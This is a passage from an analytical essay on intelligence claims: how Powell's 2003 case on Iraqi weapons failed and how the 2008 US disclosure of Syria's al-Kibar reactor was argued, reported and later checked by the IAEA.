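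He also exposed forged documents, given to the IAEA by several governments, that seemed to show Iraq agreeing to buy uranium from Niger, in West Africa. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, President George W. Bush had made the broader claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Powell left that claim out of his briefing eight days later.

The IAEA compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the papers were not authentic. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from the official American inquiry into the intelligence, lists some of the forgers' mistakes. They misspelled words, gave officials the wrong titles and referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The papers reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the State Department's analysts soon doubted them. But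 the CIA's analysts took months to ask for copies, and the agency withdrew its reports on the deal only in April 2003, after the invasion.

ElBaradei told the Council that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On the same day, according to the United Nations summary, Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament work would take months, rather than weeks or years. The Bush administration did not accept ElBaradei's finding, and on 16 March Vice President Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong.

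### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the coalition controlled Iraq's sites and files and had access to its officials. The CIA directed the search for weapons through the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, mostly American, British and Australian. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, delivered its main report in autumn 2004. The group had to establish what Iraq had possessed, and it did not investigate how American analysts had gone wrong.

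The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons by about 1992 but kept a biological plant until 1996, when the UN supervised its demolition. The group found no sign that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991. When a Ugandan businessman offered some in 2001, the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down because of the sanctions.

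Most of Sabri's denials about weapons were true. The group judged that Saddam Hussein still hoped to make chemical weapons once sanctions ended, and his intelligence service had kept small secret laboratories for work on chemicals and poisons. The WMD Commission notes that only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm. That may be one reason Iraqi officers on the recordings sounded as though they had something to hide.

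### Why the tubes fitted rockets

The tubes Iraq was trying to buy were made of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. They were 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket already used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, as Iraq had told inspectors in 1996. At least fourteen countries made rockets with this alloy.

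The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought these tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to make good rotors, the parts of a centrifuge that spin the gas. Its Oak Ridge laboratory tested them and found that they could enrich uranium, but not well. A prototype with carbon-fibre rotors that Iraq had built before 1991 would have done four to five times as much enrichment work. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines with the aluminium tubes to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year, and no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run that many.

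The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was old. It pointed to two early designs with thick-walled rotors, the Beams and the Zippe. The Energy Department objected that the tubes did not match the best version of the Zippe and that nobody had ever got the Beams past a pilot plant. The CIA also hired contractors to spin the tubes. In January 2003 the contractors reported results suggesting that the tubes were too weak. They corrected their figures after the CIA questioned the method, but the Energy Department did not believe the correction.

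The tolerances Powell had emphasized were weak evidence that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, the Energy Department pointed out that they were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to modify the tubes heavily to make rotors, so there was little point in demanding such precision beforehand. The department added that inexperienced engineers often specify too much precision when they copy equipment.

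Iraqis later gave the Survey Group much the same explanation. Their rockets had been landing too far apart, and the engineers had tightened the specifications to try to fix this, without having time to study the cause. Corrosion had pitted older tubes and caused misfires, which could explain the protective coating. But shortly before the war Iraq was accepting poorer tubes of its own make, which does not fit this explanation well. The group attributed this inconsistency largely to bureaucratic confusion and engineers' fear of their superiors.

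The commission blamed the mistake mainly on analysts who had not done enough research. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, told the other agencies that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, which the Energy Department had circulated within the government in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

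The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed with most other agencies that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, relying on weaker evidence that included the report about uranium from Niger. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not doing so.

### Curveball

Almost everything American agencies believed about Iraq's mobile laboratories came from Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence passed its notes on him to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's collectors thought their job was to pass the information on, and that analysts should decide whether he was telling the truth. But from their desks, analysts could only confirm that his story was consistent and technically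 possible.

The Germans refused to let Americans question Curveball, saying that he would not talk to them and spoke no English. In May 2000 they allowed one American official to meet him, to check for signs that he had been exposed to germs in the fatal accident he described. The test was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. No American officer debriefed him until March 2004.

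The October 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". According to the WMD Commission, these were Curveball and three others, who had each supplied a single report. One of the three was the Iraqi major whom the DIA had already labelled a fabricator, and another withdrew his story in October 2003.

Satellite pictures also contradicted Curveball's claim that trucks carrying the laboratories drove in and out of a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, because they showed a wall across the route. Two foreign intelligence services had pointed this out in 2001. CIA analysts set it aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites.

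According to a 2005 Los Angeles Times investigation, UN inspectors searched the site on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech, and their findings contradicted Curveball's account. Powell had not named the place, so other ministers could not connect the search with his drawings. On 7 March Blix reported that his teams had found mobile food-testing laboratories but no evidence of banned activity in them.

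Some CIA officers had been trying to stop their colleagues from relying on Curveball. Over lunch in the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence representative told the head of the CIA division that dealt with Germany that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but warned that his service would deny this officially. In December one of the division's officers argued heatedly about Curveball with the CIA's leading analyst of Iraqi biological weapons. The analyst won, mainly because her colleagues thought she knew the case best.

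On 20 December the Germans again refused access, but agreed that the Americans could use the information publicly if they protected the source. On 27 January the CIA's office in Germany reported that nobody had been able to verify the information.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The division chief told the commission that he had warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, shortly before the speech, and had mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin did not remember a meeting, and Tenet said that Curveball never came up in the call. Two colleagues remembered the division chief telling them about his conversation with McLaughlin. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some of the doubts, but found no evidence that anyone passed them on to Powell.

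Once Americans could investigate the story in Iraq, they found evidence that contradicted it. Curveball's former office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the accident. Two trailers that American troops had found in 2003 were for making hydrogen. When CIA officers finally questioned him and showed him the wall, he could not explain it. The agency withdrew his reports in May 2004 and concluded that he had probably invented the story to win asylum.

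### The prisoner who linked Iraq to al-Qaeda

The prisoner Powell cited on Iraqi training for al-Qaeda was Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had run a training camp in Afghanistan. Pakistani forces captured him in late 2001, and the CIA soon sent him to Egypt for interrogation, where he made the claim.

By February 2002, DIA analysts doubted the prisoner's account of Iraqi training. He could not say which Iraqis had been involved, what materials they had used or where the training had taken place, and the analysts thought he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose. In January 2003 the CIA added a warning to its paper on Iraq and terrorism that he was not in a position to know whether any training had happened. Powell described him as a senior terrorist who had told his story in detail, and mentioned none of these reservations.

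Al-Libi retracted the claim in January 2004, after returning to American custody, and the CIA withdrew the reports based on it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published his explanation in a second report on Iraq in 2006. He said his interrogators had asked him about links between al-Qaeda and Iraq, a subject he knew nothing about. When he struggled to make up a story, they shut him in a small box for hours and then beat him. After that he told them what they seemed to want.

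Al-Libi's retraction, made while he was a prisoner, did not prove that his original claim was false, and the CIA could not be certain when he had been lying. But the committee found no credible report that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members anywhere, and al-Libi had never given a name or place that anyone could check. He died in a Libyan prison in 2009.

### Which claims could be tested in time

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Who could have tested it before the war | Result |
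|---|---|---|---|
| An officer ordered his men to clear out the scrap areas | Recorded call | Any Arabic speaker | The State Department's own translation contained no such order |
| Iraq removed chemical weapons from Taji before an inspection | Two satellite images | Inspectors, and governments with their own satellites | Blix called routine activity just as likely; Iraq had no chemical stockpile |
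| The aluminium tubes were for centrifuges | Seized tubes and their specifications | The IAEA, or any country with rocket engineers | The IAEA rejected it by 7 March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group agreed |
| The magnets were for centrifuges | Reports of attempted purchases | The IAEA | The IAEA found no sign of it; Iraq had no enrichment programme |
| Iraq held 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | Estimate from old records and satellite images | Inspectors, but only in part | Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991 |
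| Iraq kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | Gaps in Iraq's accounts | Inspectors, but only in part | Post-war searchers found none |
| Iraq made germs in mobile laboratories | Informants, mainly Curveball | German intelligence, and inspectors if they had known his story | The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004 |
| Iraq trained al-Qaeda members | One prisoner | Only those who held him or read his interrogation reports | He retracted it in January 2004 |

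The inspectors could quickly expose errors about things that had a known location or a paper trail. The IAEA could measure a tube, read committee minutes or compare letterheads without knowing how the Americans had learned about them. It could also ask the Iraqis for their explanation and test it.

Claims that something was hidden somewhere in Iraq were harder to check, because finding one building empty did not prove that others were. Blix put the burden on Iraq to produce evidence that it had destroyed its old weapons. In some cases that was nearly impossible, because Iraq had poured some of its anthrax and chemical ingredients into the ground years earlier, and Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure how much.

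The claims from Curveball and al-Libi each depended on whether one man was telling the truth, and only people who knew his identity and history could judge that. There was a serious reason to keep Curveball's identity secret, since the CIA believed that Iraq would kill his family if he was exposed. But a government could have protected him and still given inspectors the address he described. Al-Libi's claims included no such address, and secrecy hid the weakness of the evidence even from most American officials.

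### Analysts' error or political selection?

There are two main explanations for why so many false claims reached the Security Council. One is that analysts made honest mistakes. The other is that officials who wanted a war chose the evidence that suited them, or pressed analysts to supply it.

The official inquiries mostly supported the first. President Bush set up the WMD Commission in February 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, with Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, as chairmen. In March 2005 it told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, but that it had found no sign that anyone had changed a judgment under political pressure. In July 2004 the Senate committee had also found no such pressure.

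The commission thought experience had misled the analysts. In 1991 they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than they had believed, and they were determined not to be fooled again. They assumed that Iraq had weapons and treated evidence to the contrary as a sign of Iraqi deception. One CIA paper called Iraq's true statement that the tubes were for rockets a "cover story". The commission also found that some of the apparent growth in activity at Iraqi chemical sites may have come from American satellites photographing them more often.

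The timing supports this explanation for the biological claims. Curveball's reports began in January 2000, a year before Bush took office, and the agencies raised their estimate of the threat that year. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, though the British were more cautious about the tubes.

But the finding that there was no pressure relies heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and the commission's other evidence is mixed. A senior intelligence officer described a climate in which many analysts thought war was inevitable. CIA weapons analysts said that managers rewarded work that agreed with the consensus. After the war, the agency forced out analysts who had pressed it to correct its mistakes. However, in a 2004 survey, only 17 per cent of the CIA's weapons analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared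 with 23 per cent across its analytical branch. The weapons analysts' workplace may have been no more fearful than an ordinary bureaucracy.

The commission did not examine how officials had used the intelligence they received, because it had no authority to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this made the commission's recommendations hard to judge, because the commission wanted policymakers to push analysts harder when too much pushing by the White House might have been the problem. The Senate committee had put off the same question. In 2008 it reported that most official statements about Iraq's weapons had matched the intelligence of the time, but that the intelligence had not supported the suggestion that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

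Error is the better explanation for why the American government believed that Iraq had weapons, but it doesn't explain why Powell's speech added words to an Iraqi officer's telephone call or left out the disagreement of Powell's own intelligence bureau about the tubes. Nor does it explain why the case against Iraq was stated with more certainty each time officials prepared it for the public. In May 2002 the White House asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, before the agencies had written a secret estimate on which to base it. When officials later tried to make the two documents agree, they removed phrases such as "we assess".

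### Powell's own verdict

Powell said in September 2005 that people in the intelligence agencies had known some of the sources were bad and had not spoken up. "That devastated me," he said. He was right about Curveball and the Iraqi major. He had less reason to complain about the tubes, because his own analysts had told him in writing that the comparison he used was wrong.

Powell later said that he regretted the speech but had thought it was correct when he gave it. In a 2016 interview with Frontline, he called it a great intelligence failure. He also said that Bush had already decided on military action before the speech. If so, the inspectors' findings in February and March could discredit the evidence but were unlikely to stop the war.

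## The release of the al-Kibar photographs, 24 April 2008

The American officials who released photographs of al-Kibar on 24 April 2008 were explaining an attack that Israel had already carried out, whereas Powell had argued for a war that had not begun. Israeli aircraft had destroyed the building, near the Euphrates in the desert of eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. Syria protested that Israel had violated its airspace and otherwise said little. Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018, according to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research group.

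The officials did not need anyone's vote, so they had less reason than Powell to exaggerate. But the building no longer existed, so inspectors could not enter it to check the officials' claims, as they could at many of the sites Powell named.

In a single day, CIA director Michael Hayden and other officials briefed congressional committees behind closed doors, and officials then briefed reporters and gave them a video of about ten minutes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that collects government documents, has the transcript of the press briefing, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The speakers appear in it only as "senior" officials because reporters had agreed not to name them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) was on the record, but it was short and described none of the photographs.

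### Why the Americans waited, and why they stopped

An administration official told the reporters that the administration's first concern had been to prevent a war. If the world learned that Israel had destroyed a Syrian reactor, Syria would be under great pressure to retaliate, and the fighting could spread. By April 2008 the administration thought this danger had lessened.

Congress had also been pressing for more information. The administration had briefed 22 senior members in September and October 2007. Two of them, the Republicans Peter Hoekstra and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, soon argued in the Wall Street Journal that every member should hear the facts (Crail, *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*).

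The official then listed what the administration hoped to gain. North Korea, which the Americans accused of helping to build the reactor, owed a full account of its activities to the other countries in the Six-Party Talks on its nuclear programme (the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and Japan). It might be more candid once it learned how much the Americans knew. Other governments might enforce the Security Council's resolutions on Iran's nuclear work more firmly and join in pressing Syria to change its policies in the region. President Bush repeated the points about North Korea and Iran five days later. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, he wanted the North Koreans to understand that "we may know more about you than you think".

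North Korea already knew much of this. The U.S. State Department explained in *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable to all its embassies and consulates, that it had been raising the matter with the North Koreans since September 2007. A department spokesman also indicated that the North Koreans had known the United States was about to go public.

Bill Gertz reported another explanation, from congressional aides, in his Washington Times column (2008). A recent concession allowed North Korea to leave its uranium enrichment and its dealings with Syria out of its formal declaration. The aides thought the administration was publishing the Syrian story to "inoculate" the talks against critics of that arrangement. Crail's account is consistent with this explanation. North Korea did not respond to the release, and Crail thought its silence seemed to match a tentative agreement that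 it would not deny what the Americans said.

The official motive and the aides' version are compatible, since a government can want both to warn North Korea and to protect a deal with it. The administration could have warned North Korea privately, but it could answer the complaints from Congress only through disclosure.

Gertz reported that Israel had blocked disclosure since the autumn because it technically owned information it had shared with the CIA. By April it was more worried about growing tension with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The Jerusalem Post reported that some Israeli defence officials were still uneasy about the release.

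### What could be seen from above

The intelligence officials said that from 2001 the United States had information about contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials, which analysts later traced back to about 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but they didn't know where the work was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite pictures of the area and found a large unidentified building near a place they called al-Kibar. The State Department said in the cable that analysts had classed it as an "enigmatic" site by the autumn of 2006.

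The pictures showed a plain, box-shaped building. Analysts went back to older images, but the only good ones showed the exterior already complete. An intelligence official said the building had none of the outward signs of a reactor, such as a massive electricity supply, heavy ventilation or a cooling system.

Outside analysts made about as much progress using commercial satellite images. In *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, Albright and Brannan (2007) identified the site in an image taken on 10 August 2007, four weeks before the strike. They noticed a pumping station on the river about 780 metres away and suggested that the tall building "may house" a reactor. The IAEA also studied satellite images that autumn but reached no conclusion.

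In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken at ground level, inside and outside the building, over a period of time, and these convinced the analysts. Hayden later claimed in a speech that the CIA would soon have concluded that the building was a reactor even without its foreign partner's report, because Syria was laying pipes to the Euphrates that spring for a huge cooling system. In *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), which quotes the speech at length, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis wrote on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded, that he was inherently suspicious of accounts in which the agency did everything well. Pipes to a river would also have been consistent with several kinds of plant.

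### Why this kind of reactor makes plutonium

The officials said the building held a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily and keeps a chain reaction going. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting the next atom. A reactor of this kind therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down.

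Ordinary water can slow the neutrons in a reactor, but it also absorbs so many of them that the fuel needs extra uranium-235. Adding it takes an enrichment plant, which is expensive and difficult to build. Very pure graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a graphite reactor can run on natural uranium. Carbon dioxide gas flows through the core and carries the heat away.

While the reactor runs, some uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium-239 within days. If the operators take the fuel out fairly early, most of the plutonium is plutonium-239, the isotope bomb-makers want. The operators must then dissolve the fuel and chemically extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing.

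A graphite reactor therefore offers a route to a bomb that avoids enrichment. The basic design is old and well known. Britain built such reactors at Calder Hall in the 1950s, and a reporter pointed out at the briefing that Syria might have obtained the technology without North Korean help. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA in 2026, still described it as a type that could quickly produce material for weapons, according to Murphy (2026).

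### Matching the two sets of pictures

Analysts first had to establish that the interior photographs came from the building at al-Kibar. They compared the ground photographs with satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. They could also follow a trail from one picture to the next, from a crawlspace by the reactor to a wall, then to a window and a ventilation duct, and finally to the outside, where a satellite image showed the same duct coming out of the same window.

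Some of the ground photographs were taken before Syria added thin outer walls and a false roof to the building. Without them, its outline resembled that of the reactor at Yongbyon, which had made the plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Officials argued that Syria had added them to hide that shape.

Reporters could compare the outlines themselves, but they could not follow the trail of photographs because the officials released only a few of the dozens they had. For that step, they had to rely on an official's word ("I'm here to assure you"), just as Powell's audience had to trust him about who was speaking on the recordings.

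The video then presented evidence that the object inside was a reactor. One photograph showed a steel liner, a large shell with a network of small pipes on the outside. The narrator said the pipes would carry water to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. Another photograph showed the liner inside a half-built vessel of reinforced concrete. A third showed rows of vertical tubes at the top of the vessel, before workers had poured concrete around them. Fuel and control rods would pass through such tubes. The video set this photograph beside one of the top of the Yongbyon reactor, which had a similar arrangement.

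The photographs were much stronger evidence than a suspicious truck, because an ordinary factory has no use for a steel-lined concrete vessel with its own cooling pipes and dozens of vertical channels through the top.

Analysts also tested other explanations. The site had no power lines or switching equipment, so it was not a power station. It lacked the fuel store and turbines of an oil-fired plant, and no pipes led away to fields or a water-treatment works. Hayden said in September 2008 that the team had listed the evidence that contradicted each hypothesis, and that the reactor hypothesis had been the hardest to refute. The officials gave less evidence against a research reactor, saying only that the design suited research less well than facilities Syria had already made public.

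They had also considered whether North Korea might be building the reactor for its own use, to replace Yongbyon, which it had promised to shut down. They decided that Syria wanted the reactor for itself and that North Korea was building it for money.

Syria's own demolition of the site provided the last piece of evidence. Syrian crews covered the bombed building with tarpaulins, often worked at night, and blew up the remains on 10 October 2007. The explosion cleared away the light walls and exposed the heavy concrete parts. Analysts said the reactor vessel, the shielded heat-exchanger rooms and a probable storage pool for used fuel were where their computer model, built from the photographs, had placed them. Syria had buried the remains by the end of the month and later put up a new building on the spot.

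A commenter on Lewis's blog, replying to a reader who suspected Israel of faking the photographs, argued roughly that a forger would have needed to know months in advance what lay under the roof. The argument has one gap. The Americans published their computer model only after the demolition, so outsiders had to trust that analysts had not adjusted it to fit the ruins.

### Was it a copy of Yongbyon?

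Reporters often went further than the officials. Robin Wright of the Washington Post, who had just come from the briefing, told PBS NewsHour that the Americans were claiming "almost an exact replica" of the North Korean reactor. The narrator had said only that the tube arrangement was similar and that analysts thought the two reactors were similar in size and capacity.

The picture of the tubes let outsiders test this. In Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), Lewis and other enthusiasts counted the openings and found far fewer than at Yongbyon. Lewis later gave the totals as 61 at al-Kibar and 97 at Yongbyon. If the cores were spheres and their width was proportional to the number of openings, the Syrian core would have about a fifth of the volume. He estimated that it would make about one kilogram of plutonium a year, against five to seven at Yongbyon. At that rate,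 Syria would have needed several years to collect enough for one bomb.

Hayden repeated that the reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. In *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*, Lewis then conceded that his own method was rough, because a core of the same size might have fewer openings. He had measured the collapsed vessel at about ten metres, a tight but not clearly impossible fit for a reactor like Yongbyon's.

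The argument mattered for judging how urgent the threat was, though Lewis never doubted that al-Kibar was a reactor. Some of his readers suggested that a defector had sold the Israelis old photographs of Yongbyon and claimed they were from Syria. The different number of openings makes that less likely, unless the photographer took the pictures before Yongbyon's builders had put in all the tubes.

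### How sure the officials were

One intelligence official said they had told the president four things, and he graded each by the amount of evidence behind it.

| Claim | Confidence | Evidence the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs of the inside, satellite images and pictures of the ruins |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High | One photograph of two officials together, and a spoken summary |
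| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, higher afterwards | The likeness to Yongbyon, and a spoken summary of a cargo and visits |
| Its plutonium was for a weapons programme | Low | No sign of a peaceful use, and Syria's secrecy |

The officials said they believed the last claim but had low confidence in it, which puzzled the reporters. Analysts thought a weapons programme very likely because they could think of no other reason for Syria to spend so much money and take such a risk. Their confidence was low because they had found no other parts of a programme, such as a plant to extract the plutonium. One official said that keeping evidence and assessment apart was a lesson of "previous experience", presumably meaning Iraq.

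Officials gave their confidence levels only in answer to questions. The video and the White House statement left them out. The statement said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, and the State Department used the same words in its background points for embassies, without mentioning low confidence. A foreign minister who heard only the embassy's version would therefore have learned less about the doubts than a reporter who stayed for the questions.

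Later summaries sometimes attached the low confidence to the wrong claim. According to a note published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans had low confidence that the building was a reactor. The transcript clearly shows that they gave that claim their highest confidence rating.

The strongest claim, that the building was a reactor, was enough to put Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which required it to declare any new nuclear facility, even a peaceful one, as soon as it decided to build it. The case for preventive bombing depended much more on the weakest claim, that the reactor was meant for weapons, so the White House treated Syria's cover-up as further proof of bad intentions. In Iraq, analysts had read concealment as proof of weapons that no longer existed, but at al-Kibar they had photographs of what Syria was hiding.

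The administration official said that the United States had considered diplomacy backed by a threat of force, but Israel, which saw the reactor as a threat to its existence, struck without seeking or receiving a "green light" from Washington.

### What the officials withheld or did not know

The officials would not say who had taken the photographs. When asked whether they came from another country's intelligence service, one official said he could say only that "we acquired the photos". The San Diego public radio station KPBS (2008) reported that the photographer was presumably an Israeli spy. The State Department was more open with its embassies. It told them that Israel had supplied information on the reactor and that American agencies had spent months corroborating it from their own sources.

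Publishing interior photographs showed Syria that someone with a camera had been inside more than once. The release probably did less harm than it would have a year earlier, when the site was still busy and the photographer might have gone back. The officials did not say when the pictures were taken, and those dates could have helped Syria work out who had been there.

Officials mostly described the evidence about North Korea rather than showing it. They cited visits to Syria by senior staff from Yongbyon, purchases of equipment, a cargo that probably went to al-Kibar in 2006, and a delegation that arrived soon after the strike. They did not say what was in the cargo. The only photograph of a North Korean showed Chon Chibu, who ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon, with Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Michigan Public (2008), carrying a report by National Public Radio,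 described them as posing cheerfully on a city street. A car behind them had Syrian number plates, but the picture was undated and proved only that the two men had met.

The Christian Science Monitor's *With Syria 'reactor' video, U.S. sends a warning* reported that Congress had seen a video of North Koreans inside the plant, but KPBS found no such pictures among those the officials offered. When a reporter asked about such pictures, an official said there was nothing more compelling than what he had shown. Lewis thought the evidence of North Korean involvement was less impressive than early press reports had suggested, and wondered how much the Syrians could have done alone. "Medium" seems a fair grade for what the public could see. But the White House said it was "convinced" of North Korean help.

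The largest gap was the fuel. A reactor of this type needs many tonnes of uranium metal rods, and nobody could say where Syria would get them. When a reporter asked, one intelligence official checked with a colleague whether there was anything he could share, and the colleague answered "No, sir." Crail pointed out that Syria had extracted uranium from phosphates only on a laboratory scale, and that without a source of fuel it was unclear when the reactor could have started. The officials had said it was weeks or possibly months from operating because all the work visible from outside was complete by early August 2007. The IAEA did not announce that it had found the fuel until September 2026, when it reported 55 tonnes of rods at a site in Syria (Al-Monitor, 2026).

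The officials also knew of no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar. One official said that the reactor made no sense without one, and a reporter then made the same point. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and Brannan worked, concluded that the lack of a known plant gave "little confidence" that the reactor belonged to an active weapons programme. A writer in Commentary, an American magazine, answered that the Americans hadn't known about North Korean help with the reactor either until they discovered it. That is a fair warning against treating a gap in intelligence as proof that nothing is there, but it isn't evidence that Syria had a plant. Syria might also have planned to build one later, since the used fuel would not have been ready to reprocess for some time.

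### Congress and Damascus

Members of Congress were angry, mostly about the delay. According to The Washington Times (2008), Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained that the administration had kept the matter from members for eight months and then told them six hours before the public. Silvestre Reyes, the Democrat who chaired the committee, spoke of a "veil of secrecy". The Jerusalem Post's *White House statement* reported that Hoekstra still called the reactor a serious case of proliferation.

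The administration may have hoped to protect the talks with North Korea, but the briefing drew a mixed response in Congress. Hoekstra said the damage to relations with Congress would make any agreement harder to approve, but Joseph Biden, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the talks remained the best chance of ending North Korea's proliferation.

Syria denied the allegations and compared them to the case made against Iraq in 2003. Its embassy in Washington hoped that the public would be "more cautious and aware this time around". An editorial in the ruling Baath Party's newspaper said that the pictures called to mind Powell and his dossier of photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SYRIA* (2008). Officials in Damascus and at Syrian embassies also attributed the release to several political motives, including pressure on North Korea. Mohammad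 Habbash, a member of Syria's parliament, told The Christian Science Monitor that the aim was to wreck peace talks between Syria and Israel.

The comparison with Powell was a good reason to ask for proof, but it was not evidence about al-Kibar. AFP's *Atomic expert questions US claim over Syrian 'reactor'* (2008) reports President Bashar al-Assad saying that Israel had hit a military site under construction and asking why Syria would build a nuclear plant in open desert without anti-aircraft defences. But missile batteries would have drawn attention to a building that, according to the US, Syria had gone to great lengths to make inconspicuous. Assad also did not say what the military building was for, whereas Iraq's reply to Powell had at least given inspectors explanations they could test.

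### What outside experts made of the pictures

Most specialists who published an opinion that week accepted the central claim. Albright and Brannan called the new information a "dramatic confirmation" that the site was a reactor. Lewis had greeted news of the coming briefing with relief that there was "finally, some evidence", in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008). (BoE, for "Box on the Euphrates", was the blog's name for the building.) A contributor to the political blog emptywheel (2008), who had trained in nuclear physics and did not trust the Bush administration, admitted to having trouble with the story because the pictures were "clearly" of a nuclear reactor. The contributor claimed no expertise in reactor design, but this opinion carries some extra weight because it went against the writer's own suspicions.

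Some of the doubts were about forgery. William Beeman, an anthropologist at the University of Minnesota, passed on an anonymous note from a colleague with a security clearance, and Daragahi published it in *SYRIA* (2008), a post on a Los Angeles Times blog. The colleague alleged that the CIA had "enhanced" an image, citing a part of the building that looked sharper than the rest, and noticed that the ruins looked rectangular in one picture and square in another.

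World Politics Review's *Syria PhotoShop Angle* answered most of these objections. The sharp image came from the opening of the video, where a satellite picture gradually turns into a computer model, which the narrator later identifies as a model. The two pictures of the ruins were taken from different angles, and Syrian crews seemed to have begun clearing the site in the time between them. Still, by blending a photograph into a model, the CIA had made it easier to mistake one for the other.

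The AFP report also quoted an unnamed nuclear physicist close to the IAEA, who said that the pictures showed only raw construction, without the piping a plutonium reactor needs in its walls, and that the plant would have needed at least two more years. His claim about the piping is weak, because the photographs were taken at different stages of construction and one showed a liner covered in pipes. His two-year estimate is harder to dismiss, because the public saw no picture of the finished interior and the officials themselves said that testing might have taken months.

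*US Syria Claims Arouse Doubt*, a news analysis reposted by The Muslim Observer, called the video less ambitious and more focused than the case against Iraq. It found the video compelling at face value but noted that there was no independent way to verify where the pictures came from.

The United States briefed the IAEA the same day, and the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised the Americans for withholding the information and Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could examine it. Yousry Abushady, an IAEA inspector who had once led the agency's safeguards work on North Korea and had been there 15 times, thought the Americans were wrong. According to Porter (2017), he concluded that no reactor of the Yongbyon type could have been under construction at al-Kibar, and on 26 April he sent the head of safeguards a technical assessment of the video.

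## How the al-Kibar claims were checked, 2008 to 2026

In April 2008, Mohamed ElBaradei complained that the IAEA had learned of al-Kibar too late. According to the IAEA's chronology of the case, the agency received the American information on 24 April, more than seven months after the raid. The delay was a practical loss because Syria had long since cleared the site, as the agency noted in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), one of many reports with that title.

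Inspectors could have measured the concrete vessel, counted the tubes and questioned the staff if the building had still been standing. Crail (2008), in *IAEA Report Raises Suspicions on Syrian Site*, wrote that the bombing, the bulldozing and the new building on the site had made the investigation much harder. If the Americans had told the IAEA about the reactor in spring 2007, when they obtained the ground photographs, ElBaradei could have asked for a visit while it was still there. Syria might have refused, and the request would have warned it that someone had found the site. But Syria would probably have struggled to keep inspectors out of a building that satellites could still photograph.

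### Uranium in the soil

Syria let inspectors visit al-Kibar once, in June 2008. According to the Washington Institute, an American research group on the Middle East, the inspectors took samples on 23 June, and Syria then suspended cooperation, saying it was waiting for the results. The samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium, so they did not occur naturally in the local rock.

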